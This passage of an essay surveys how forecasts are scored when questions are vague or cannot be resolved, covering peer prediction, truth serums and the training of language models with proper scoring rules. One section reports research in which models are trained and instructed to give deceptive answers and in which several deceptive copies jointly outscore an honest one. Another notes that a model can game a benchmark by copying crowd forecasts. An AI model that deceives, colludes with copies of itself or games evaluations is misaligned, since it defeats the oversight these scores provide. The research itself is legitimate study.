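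Suppose a forecaster gives 0.2 to "a suit" and 0.3 to "not a suit". If exactly one of these claims must be true, the forecast is a mistake, because 0.45 and 0.55 have a lower total squared error whichever one is true. But if a borderline outfit makes neither claim true, and both then count as 0, the total squared error is 0.13 for the original forecast and 0.51 for the alternative. Once this outcome is possible, the original forecast is reasonable, and for this forecaster it is the best one. Williams's result doesn't determine which truth values borderline claims have, so an organiser can use it to score them only after someone has settled that.

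In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson defends the view that every vague claim is either true or false. On this view, there is an exact point at which a jacket becomes a suit jacket, but nobody can know where it is, and a confidence of 0.6 is ordinary uncertainty about a hidden fact.

| View of the borderline outfit | Best forecast, "a suit" | Best forecast, "not a suit" | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
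| 0.6 true that it is a suit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Neither claim is true, and both count as 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Both false |
| True or false, with a 0.6 chance of true | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes or no, but nobody knows which |

On Smith's view, a yes or no on a borderline case misstates the truth. The best forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.7 if the resolver always rounds 0.6 up to yes, and falls to 0.2 if it always answers no, as UMA did. Polymarket could not record 0.6, because a yes share can pay only 0, one half or 1. Just 0.02% of the final vote on the suit went to 50-50. It is also unclear where the 0.6 would come from. Researchers could survey people and find that 60% call the outfit a suit, but that measures how people use the word, which may not be the same as a degree of truth.

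If borderline cases make neither claim true, the organiser has to accept forecasts that sum to less than 1. In practice, the organiser adds "borderline" as a third answer, like the one for annulment, and the forecast becomes 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The organiser then needs agreement on which cases are borderline, but not a degree of truth. That agreement may be hard to get, because "borderline" is itself vague and more than nine in ten votes treated the suit market as having a definite answer.

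On Williamson's view, the ordinary scoring rules are correct, but the outcome of a borderline case is unknown. Annulling borderline cases would move the best forecast to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Recording the resolver's own probability of 0.6 would keep it at 0.5, as on Smith's view. The two views then differ only on how to score someone who has seen the outfit and says 0.6. On Smith's view this forecast is exactly right and should score 0, while on Williamson's it is a good guess about a hidden fact and should score 0.24. This difference affects comparisons between different sets of questions, but not what a forecaster should report. The drawback of Williamson's view is that nobody could ever check whether the resolver's 0.6 was calibrated.

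### Strict rules

Organisers can also try to make the verdict match the event. The essay *Systematizing Epistemics* compares their options to accounting, where the American system relies on detailed rules and the international one on broad principles. The essay argues that forecasters usually want clear rules, while readers want the answer to match the question's intended meaning.

There is some evidence that clear rules reduce disputes. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found that 0.31% of 529,408 Polymarket markets with dispute records were disputed. The rate was 0.08% for markets resolved by an automatic price feed, 0.15% for those that relied on a sports official, and 1.01% for those with no identifiable source. It was 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a keyword.

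Adding text to a market's rules doesn't necessarily reduce disputes. Compared with similar markets, the odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules, and 3.8 times as high if the rules had any clause for unusual cases, such as a postponement or a tie. Among markets with such clauses, those with fuller coverage had fewer disputes. Mahrous plausibly suggests that writers add these clauses when they expect trouble, and doesn't claim that the clauses cause disputes.

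A question can also be useless even if nobody disputes how it resolves. Tradesports had a strict rule and applied it. *Systematizing Epistemics* gives the example of a question meant to elicit forecasts of COVID-19 cases in early 2020, where forecasters end up predicting how fast countries deployed tests. Dispute rates don't measure this problem, because nobody challenges a verdict that follows the letter of the rules.

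Organisers can clarify a question's wording after it opens. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,549 clarifications by question creators across 185,550 Polymarket questions. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer. Polymarket's documentation says clarifications should not change a question's fundamental intent, but deciding whether one does also takes judgement. A forecaster who answered before a clarification is scored under wording they never saw, so they have to predict the organiser's edits as well as the event.

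### Trusted people

Question writers can instead write shorter criteria and trust someone to apply the question's purpose. Metaculus can appoint a resolution council, one or more people who decide a question according to their own understanding of the facts. This suits long-term questions, where nobody can foresee every complication.

Forecasters still predict the verdict when a council decides it, but a council can make the verdict more likely to match the event. In the earlier example, suppose readers care about the loose reading. If the chance that the resolver uses it rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the best report rises from 0.66 to 0.86, close to the 0.9 that readers want.

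This depends on forecasters knowing and trusting the council. A commenter on *Systematizing Epistemics* doubts that flexible resolution can work beyond a small group of like-minded people, and says that uncertainty about how questions will resolve does more harm than the occasional wrong answer. Members may also change before a long-running question resolves, and their past rulings become precedents that forecasters study instead of the subject. A council could publish its members' votes, which would at least show when a case was close, but a vote of three to two wouldn't mean that the claim was 60% true.

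Conflicts of interest are a more practical problem. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. One prominent voter defended this by saying the choice was "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". A council of paid experts barred from betting would be a third option, but using it for every dispute would be expensive, since Polymarket had more than 1,150 in the first months of 2026. Kalshi decides disputes internally, which makes one company accountable but requires traders to trust it. AI resolvers cost less and have no bets, but they still have to choose how to interpret the question.

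### Fallback sources

Some failures can be fixed without longer rules or a council. If a question depends on one organisation's figures and that organisation stops publishing them, a second named source can supply the answer. *Systematizing Epistemics* suggests asking for "the best published estimate" instead of the number from a single source. A question worded this way can still be resolved after more kinds of change, but somebody has to judge which estimate is best. An ordered list of sources leaves less to judgement, although the second source may measure something slightly different, and the organiser must still decide when the first has failed, since a missing report may only be late.

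The essay also warns against fallback rules that are clear but pointless. For example, a rule that uses the last published value if a series ends would settle every such case, but that value might be from two years before the event.

In the discussion below the essay, its author proposes following a question's wording when it is clear and the question's intent when the wording is ambiguous. The commenter replies that people disagree about which wordings are clear. The suit dispute supports this, since traders on both sides thought the rules favoured them. Organisers therefore do better if, before anyone forecasts, they state a question's purpose in its text and name the person who will decide whether the wording is ambiguous. If they miss a problem, an early ruling can reveal it. UMA ruled on the May outfit before Zelenskyy arrived in The Hague, so a definition of "suit" published after that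 ruling could have reached traders before the summit. Traders who had already bet on another definition would still have had a fair complaint.

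## Can forecasts be scored when no one can resolve the question?

In August 2020, a health official might have wanted to know how many American lives an immediate national mask mandate would save by the end of the year. Nobody could resolve that question, because the government didn't impose the mandate and no one can observe what would have happened if it had. Other questions, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, will be answered too late to pay the forecasters. In both cases, an organiser can only score a forecast by comparing it with other forecasts.

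### Peer prediction

Suppose the question is whether the mandate would save at least 20,000 lives, and yes and no seem equally likely at first. Two forecasters study separate evidence, and each one's evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time. A forecaster whose evidence points to yes gives yes a probability of 0.8. It also gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 that the other forecaster's evidence points to yes.

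Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. As Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, the organiser pairs each participant with another at random and uses a proper scoring rule to set payments based on both reports. For example, suppose each forecaster says only yes or no. The organiser treats a yes as a 0.68 forecast that the other forecaster will say yes, and a no as a 0.32 forecast, then scores the forecast with the Brier rule. A forecaster with evidence for yes expects a penalty of 0.22 for saying yes and 0.35 for saying no. Each forecaster therefore does best by answering honestly if the other does too.

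Paying the two forecasters simply for agreeing would not work. If the answer to 90% of such questions is yes, a forecaster whose evidence points to no should still put the probability that the other says yes at about 0.62, and would therefore say yes too. Converting each report into a forecast removes this incentive to misreport, but the organiser has to know in advance how the forecasters' evidence relates to the truth.

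The guarantee also depends on the other forecaster's honesty. If the other forecaster always says yes, the penalty is 0.32², or about 0.10, for saying yes and 0.46 for saying no. Always saying yes is then the best reply, so if both do this, neither has a reason to change. Both get a better score than honest forecasters do, without reading any evidence. Liu and Chen cite a 2014 study in which participants settled on dishonest strategies like this more often than on the honest one.

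### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the organiser to know those probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(share who gave it ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. This rewards answers that are surprisingly common, even if most people reject them. Suppose 40% of respondents say yes when the average prediction was 25%. Yes earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. If the average prediction for no was 75%, no earns −0.22, although 60% chose it.

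Honest answers have a higher expected score because each forecaster's own evidence is also a clue to what evidence the others have. In the mask example, a forecaster with evidence for yes expects 68% of the others to say yes, while one with evidence for no expects 32%. Each therefore expects their own answer to be more common than the other side predicts. In a large group of honest forecasters, one with evidence for yes expects to score 0.13 by saying yes and −0.43 by saying no.

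The organiser also scores the predicted shares with a log score, measured against a perfect prediction. In the example, this lowers an honest forecaster's score by 0.13 on average, which cancels the gain from the first part. If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will, both parts are zero. The organiser must therefore give the predictions less weight than the answers for honest forecasters to score higher than they would if everyone said yes.

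Prelec's proof needs a large group whose members would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. It also assumes that they share a common prior, meaning the same beliefs before anyone sees evidence. Ghosh and colleagues write that the method needs no common prior, but this is true only in the sense that the organiser doesn't need to know the prior.

### Dominant truth serum

Liu and Chen's dominant truth serum relies on many questions rather than many forecasters per question. The organiser gives each question to three forecasters and scores each forecaster against the answer of a randomly chosen peer, treating that answer as an error-prone record of the truth. If the peer reports a probability, the organiser converts it to a yes or no by drawing "yes" with that probability. The surrogate scoring rule can then correct for the peer's errors if the organiser knows how often peers are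 wrong.

The organiser estimates those error rates from how often peers agree. Let b be the share of questions whose true answer is yes, e₁ the chance that a peer says no to a true yes, and e₀ the chance that a peer says yes to a true no. If peers' errors are independent,

one peer says yes: b(1 − e₁) + (1 − b)e₀

two peers both say yes: b(1 − e₁)² + (1 − b)e₀²

three peers all say yes: b(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − b)e₀³

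Suppose one peer says yes on 31% of questions, two peers both say yes on 19.9%, and three all say yes on 15.43%. If their reports were independent, two peers would both say yes on only 0.31² = 9.6% of questions. The three equations give b = 0.3 (the share of questions whose true answer is yes), e₁ = 0.2 (the error rate when the answer is yes) and e₀ = 0.1 (the error rate when it is no). They also have a second solution, in which b = 0.7 and peers are usually wrong. To choose between the two, the organiser must know whether yes is the true answer to more than half of the questions.

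With enough questions and forecasters, the expected score matches the one a perfect record of the outcomes would give. Forecasters then do best by reporting honestly, whether or not their peers do, as long as each peer treats all questions alike and the peers' reports carry some information. If everybody always says yes, the equations give e₁ = 0 and e₀ = 1, so the organiser can see that the reports are uninformative and gives everyone a score of zero.

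Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of human answers to questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The estimated error rates were often close to the true ones. In one set on art prices, people said yes 61% of the time when the answer was no, and the method estimated 57%. It did worse on skin lesions, where it estimated error rates of 13% and 29% when the true rates were 29% and 43%. None of the 14 estimates was higher than the true rate. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

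The estimated Brier scores were typically off by roughly 0.04 to 0.14 per person (a mean squared error between 0.002 and 0.02). That is precise enough to separate good forecasters from poor ones, but not leading AI models whose scores differ by 0.015. Liu and Chen also used data from a contest in which more than 1,000 people forecast over 100 geopolitical events, and the estimated scores roughly followed the true ones.

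The replication project described earlier used surrogate scores partly to spread forecasters' effort across all the studies. Liu and colleagues worried that forecasters who could guess which studies the project would test might ignore the rest.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler method that relies on choosing good forecasters. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes the same method for long-range scenarios and for judging which explanations are insightful.

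Forecasters scored against a peer's forecast can do better by predicting that forecast than by reporting their own belief. In the mask example, a forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a single honest peer to report 0.8 with probability 0.68 and 0.2 with probability 0.32. The average is 0.61, which is the best report under the Brier score. But a peer with the same incentive would also shift their report toward 0.5, which makes a report even closer to 0.5 better still. The only stable outcome is for both to report 0.5, the probability they shared before seeing any evidence.

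A better-informed reference group reduces this problem. If the other group had pooled enough evidence to be certain of the answer, it would report 1 or 0, and the forecaster's best prediction would be its honest belief, 0.8. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share what they find. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a certain article, a team of 50 has a 0.5% chance of missing it. This assumes that the 50 people search independently and that whoever finds the article persuades enough teammates to move the median.

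Forecasters might also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and nobody would gain by changing alone. If everybody knows that at least one of them will do the serious work, the others have to do it too in order to match. That assumption is reasonable for forecasters who care about their reputations, but less so for anonymous strangers.

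#### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues paid 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They promised one group prizes for accuracy, promised a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and entered a control group in a lottery. The table gives each group's median error in standardised units, where lower is better.

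| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

Rewarding people for predicting experts' answers worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether it produces calibrated probabilities. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, such as a value they thought had a 5% chance of being too high. On a measure using all five, the group rewarded for predicting experts (the reciprocal group) did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61). But that measure adds up the squared distances between the five numbers and the outcome, so a forecaster does best by giving the same number five times. The reciprocal group may have done worse only because it gave wider ranges.

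In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies, including a mask mandate. The teams worked separately for two weeks in 2020, and their rankings of the policies by how many lives each would save that year had a correlation of 0.83. Both teams ranked a combination of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order near the top.

That agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both teams could read the same epidemiological models. Two of the experiment's questions did resolve. They asked how many people would die in 2020 and in 2021 if policy did not change suddenly. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the forecast was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring would not have penalised either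 team for an error they both made.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, make sure that the reference forecaster knows more than the people it scores. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final report, r, then stands in for the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from p to q earns

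r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because too few people came after them to score their forecasts. To score about T forecasters on average, the organiser sets the chance of closing after each report to 1/(T + k).

The final forecaster has seen everyone's reports. If those reports are honest, it knows everything an earlier forecaster knew and more. People can't predict which way new evidence will move a well-informed belief, so the earlier forecaster's best estimate of r is its own honest probability. The formula then rewards reporting that probability, as a log score would.

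A dishonest forecaster could try to influence the final report by exaggerating. This might make later forecasters more confident, and confident agreement earns more than uncertain agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this influence shrinks as more independent evidence arrives. For forecasters whose evidence is right 80% of the time, their formula guarantees that a misreport shifts the expected final forecast by no more than one percentage point if at least 21 people forecast afterwards. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149 people. Fewer might be enough in practice, but a market on a hard question could still need many forecasters.

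Under these conditions, honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest. Repeating the previous forecast scores ln 1 = 0, so copying earns no reward, unlike in peer prediction. The proof also assumes that forecasters are fully rational, share a prior, and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. If 20 people rely on the same flawed article, the final forecaster may count it 20 times and become confident in the wrong answer.

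Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments but present none. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on scientific replications that its organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but according to the review this is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders thought they were in an ordinary market and so had no reason to bet on one another's opinions.

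### When the forecasters are language models

ForecastBench, an AI benchmark, already scores models against the human crowd's forecast on questions that haven't resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model can trivially match this standard by finding the crowd's forecast online. People can look it up too, but they usually have an incentive to beat it. Rewarding improvement on the crowd's forecast, as a self-resolving market does, would remove the reward for copying, but scoring would still have to use a later forecast in place of the truth.

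Shared training data is harder to deal with. Suppose an organiser uses the dominant truth serum on three copies of one model that always give the same answer. Any one copy then says yes exactly as often as any two, or all three, say yes together. The equations give error rates of zero however often the model is wrong, so each copy is scored as if another copy's answer were the truth.

A milder version of this problem can occur even when the models are different. Suppose news coverage points the wrong way on 10% of questions, and each model independently misreads the coverage 10% of the time. Each model is then wrong on 18% of questions, but the method estimates an error rate of 10% because it in effect measures how often a model disagrees with the news. As with AI resolvers that make the same mistakes, adding more models wouldn't help unless some used other sources.

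#### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to written answers. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, called the expert even though it can be very weak, estimates the probability of the target's text with and without seeing the source. The source's score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If seeing the source triples the probability, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. Honest answers should score higher because they contain more information about the facts behind everyone's answers.

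The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of the model, one instructed to deceive, then answered questions drawn from a set of 37,079, and the researchers trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than rewards from a judge model with 7 billion. The same training barely changed ordinary Llama models, so the score seems better at restoring honesty than at adding knowledge.

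The score's usefulness for evaluating models depended on the subject. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Many forecasting questions depend on scattered facts rather than a chain of reasoning, so the lower correlations may better indicate how well the score would work for forecasts.

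Qiu and colleagues report that the method usually detects deception better when the expert is much weaker than the models it scores. They argue that a weak expert has to rely on the source because it can't work out the answer alone. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The pattern has exceptions, including the highest rate, which came from a larger expert scoring smaller models.

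The biggest problem with using copies of one model is that they may all learn the same deception. In a test with four copies and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a single participant who deviates from honesty, not a group that deviates together.

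#### Judges that score one another

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had several models judge whether another model's answers were correct. They scored each judge by comparing its verdicts with every other judge's on two separate batches of answers. For each pair of judges and each batch, they multiplied the number of answers both called correct by the number both called incorrect. They then subtracted the number only the first judge called correct times the number only the second called correct. They multiplied the results for the two batches to get the pair's score, and added up a judge's scores with all the other judges to get its total.

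Suppose two judges agree that four answers are correct and four are incorrect, and disagree once in each direction. The batch payment is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. Two judges who approve everything get zero, so they can't use the strategy that undermines basic peer prediction. But two identical copies of a judge that approve five answers and reject five get 25, even if all ten verdicts are wrong. Chen and colleagues use judges built from different base models, which helps only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

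The reported accuracy is more than 10% higher than with existing methods on tests that include science and general-knowledge questions, and models with about 7 billion parameters can reportedly match or beat ones with 65 billion. The method adjusts how the models answer without retraining them. It keeps each judge close to its starting behaviour, which is roughly truthful under the theory's assumptions, so good initial judges may contribute as much to the results as the payments do.

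Neither study scored probabilities for future events. A developer could test peer scoring on such forecasts with fairly little effort by using questions that have already resolved. The developer would hide the outcomes, compute peer scores for several models' original forecasts, and compare the rankings with those from ordinary Brier scores. The test should include questions on which most of the models were confidently wrong, since peer scores are least reliable there. Good results would still not guarantee that the method works on questions about mask mandates or the next century, where the models may share mistakes that no resolved question has exposed.

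## Does training on a proper score produce calibrated forecasts?

When outcomes are available, a developer can use a proper scoring rule as a model's training reward. In several recent studies, this made the model's forecasts better calibrated. But the result depends on how the training method uses scores to update the model, and the studies mostly used questions with clear answers.

### From a resolved question to an update

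In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions written from news articles. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce before 1 March 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports. The model was given only articles published by 15 January. A separate resolver used later articles to record what happened. The resolver never saw the forecasts, so the model couldn't influence it, but the resolver could still make mistakes.

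In GRPO training for forecasting, the model answers the question several times, and each attempt ends in a probability. Once the outcome is known, the training program scores every attempt and subtracts the group's average from each score. It then adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose four attempts give probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the group's average.

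| Forecast | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | On average, if the true chance is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

On a single question, the update most favours the forecast of 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.5 if it is no. The honest forecast of 0.7 does best only over many similar questions, which is one reason this kind of training needs thousands of them.

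The same company, Lightning Rod Labs, had tested the procedure earlier. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*Future-as-Label*, 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with the log score on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. On 500 later questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198, and its calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.060. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely helped, so the gain didn't come from averaging out random variation.

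### Five rules with the same ideal report

In their later study, Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B separately with each rule on the same 7,076 questions, for 200 updates, with eight attempts per question. They then tested the models on 965 other questions.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
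| None (base model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 |

The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns the improper linear score into a proper one. The two beta scores let a designer choose which range of probabilities matters most.

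Models trained with each of the five rewards improved on the base model. For the Brier-trained model, the 95% interval for the improvement in Brier score was 0.012 to 0.031. Always forecasting the test set's base rate of 28.5% would have given a Brier score of about 0.204.

Rules with the same ideal report produced different forecasters because each rule penalises the same error differently. If a forecaster with belief q reports a probability that differs from q by a small amount d, its expected loss rises by about ½G″(q)d², where G is the convex function that generates the rule. For the Brier score, this increase is d² everywhere. For the log score, it is 2d² at a belief of 50% but about 10.5d² at 5%, so training with the log score puts more pressure on errors in forecasts of unlikely events.

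Beta(8,8) does the opposite, penalizing an error at 5% less than a hundred-thousandth as much as the same error at 50%. Since only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, many honest forecasts should have been low, where this reward provides almost no correction. That probably explains why it barely improved calibration. With unlimited data and training, the rules should all lead to the same forecasts, but a model that gets only 200 updates will mostly correct the errors its reward penalizes most.

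The small differences in the table are less reliable because each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had a better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066). But calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 across the log runs and from 0.059 to 0.073 across the Brier runs. Because these ranges overlap, the advantage is plausible but not established.

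Some of the remaining calibration error is due to chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 965 forecasts evenly over ten bins would still have a measured error of about 0.03, because the observed frequency in each bin varies randomly. The log-trained model's true calibration error may therefore be lower than the measured 0.043.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate three sources of forecast error: consistent bias, missing information and random noise. Across the three seeds, the Brier-trained models used more of the relevant information, while the log-trained ones had less bias and noise. The difference in noise matters more to someone who asks only once, because averaging several forecasts per question removes some of the noise. In the main run, taking the median of five attempts improved the Brier-trained model's score to 0.1610 and the log-trained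 model's to 0.1627.

The reward also affected how much the models wrote. The log-trained model's answers averaged 454 tokens and the Brier-trained model's 1,089, so some of the difference between the two models may come from longer reasoning.

### How dividing by the spread shifts the target

Standard GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that Turtel and colleagues left out of both studies. This division cancels corrections for wrong verdicts, as described earlier, and it distorts forecasts even when every verdict is right.

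The spread of rewards within a group of forecasts depends on the outcome. For the four attempts above, the standard deviation is 0.079 if the answer is yes and 0.146 if it is no. Dividing by these numbers strengthens the updates after a yes relative to those after a no. If the true chance is 0.7, the average updates for forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 become −0.64, −0.07, 0.29 and 0.42, so training now favours a forecast of 0.8 over the true 0.7.

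Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out the general effect. Let qₖ be the honest probability of answer k, and σₖ the standard deviation of the rewards when k is the true answer. In large groups, the update pushes the model towards

(qₖ / σₖ) / Σⱼ(qⱼ / σⱼ)

instead of qₖ. (GRPO adds a tiny constant to each σ to avoid dividing by zero.) With honest probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, the two ratios are 7 and 1, so the targets become 0.875 and 0.125. The targets stay honest only if all the spreads are equal. Subtracting the average is harmless by comparison, because it shrinks the expected update slightly without changing its direction.

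On yes-or-no questions, the distortion reinforces itself. When forecasts cluster closely around p, the spreads of their scores after yes and no are in the ratio 1 − p to p. This holds for any smooth, strictly proper rule, because the slopes of its yes and no scores are (1 − p)G″(p) and −pG″(p). Forecasts clustered around an honest 0.7 therefore have a target of about 0.84. Once they reach 0.84, the target is about 0.93, and it keeps moving towards certainty.

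Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already observed this. They simulated 20 types of yes-or-no question with known probabilities and trained a minimal model with the log score. Standard GRPO drove every forecast to the highest or lowest permitted value, depending on whether the true chance was above or below one half. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments, and the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

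On the gene-editing task, the two versions were right 67% and 68% of the time when Bereket and Leskovec counted any forecast above 50% as a yes. Raising a forecast from 70% to 99% doesn't change accuracy measured this way, because both count as a yes. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss severe overconfidence.

Longer lists of answers allow other distortions. If three answers have honest probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and spreads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, dividing each probability by its spread and rescaling gives targets of about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15, which make the second answer the most likely instead of the first. Ye and colleagues show that this division always sharpens a forecast if likelier answers always have smaller spreads, but otherwise it may flatten the forecast or move probability between answers.

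In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from 2025, with and without the division and tested it on Forecast-Dojo, the collection of replayed Polymarket events described earlier. The Brier scores here range from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

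The untrained model scored 0.731 in the main test, so training with the division seems to have been worse than no training. Some of the gap under the Brier reward comes from unusable outputs, which received the worst possible score. There were 121 of these with the division and 3 without it, out of 3,188. But the gap remained when Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts. It came mainly from calibration, and accuracy didn't differ significantly.

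Levy's earlier experiments also used the division. Models trained on recorded outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy blamed on the randomness of single outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing the division and says that this weakens the results. The division normally pushes forecasts to extremes, so it doesn't obviously explain the answers of 50%, but the experiments are no longer good evidence that outcomes are too noisy to learn from.

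Limits on extreme scores can also make a reward improper. To avoid infinite penalties in their log-score runs, Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.001 for the true answer as 0.001. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who thinks an event has less than about a 0.27% chance then expects a better score from reporting 0 than from reporting that chance. The limit has a tiny effect on the average score, but it encourages false certainty about rare events, and people often choose the log score to forecast those events. The Brier score needs no such limit because its penalties are always finite.

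### Training a model to search as well as forecast

The main AlphaBet system uses the Brier reward without the division. It also finds its own evidence by searching and reading a news archive restricted to each forecast date. Ye and colleagues trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events, each at several dates before the outcome, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.626 and its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. On FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

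Training on several dates per event helped even though it added no new outcomes. A version trained on one date per event, with the same number of attempts per update, scored 0.668 on Forecast-Dojo. The advantage of several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, but only 0.017 in the last three days.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the model had become better at searching or at judging evidence. They saved the articles found by the trained and untrained versions, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. The trained version's articles led to Brier scores 0.011 to 0.016 better than the untrained version's did, whichever model read them. Given the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. It also scored 0.035 better when neither had any articles, so a good part of the gain seems to come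 from a general change in how the model assigns probabilities.

Despite these gains, AlphaBet gave the true answer, on a geometric average, only about two-thirds as much probability as the crowd did on the same date. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Ye and colleagues did not train to forecast, scored 0.624 on Forecast-Dojo at its high setting, about the same as AlphaBet.

### The questions that training leaves out

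The reported calibration applies only to questions with clear answers. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that their resolver could not settle with high confidence, and in their comparison of five rules they excluded any without an unambiguous answer. Neither paper gives the number of questions dropped. A model could have the same low calibration error and still be badly wrong about how unclear questions resolve.

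AlphaBet has answer lists as well as yes-or-no questions, but assumes that exactly one answer is true. Its training discourages forecasts that don't fit this assumption, because part of the reward depends on whether the probabilities sum to between 0.95 and 1.05. If a model's honest estimates for the three companies in the earlier example were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which sum to 1.6, it would lose a third of a point for reporting them. The program would also rescale the forecast, as Forecast-Dojo's scoring code does.

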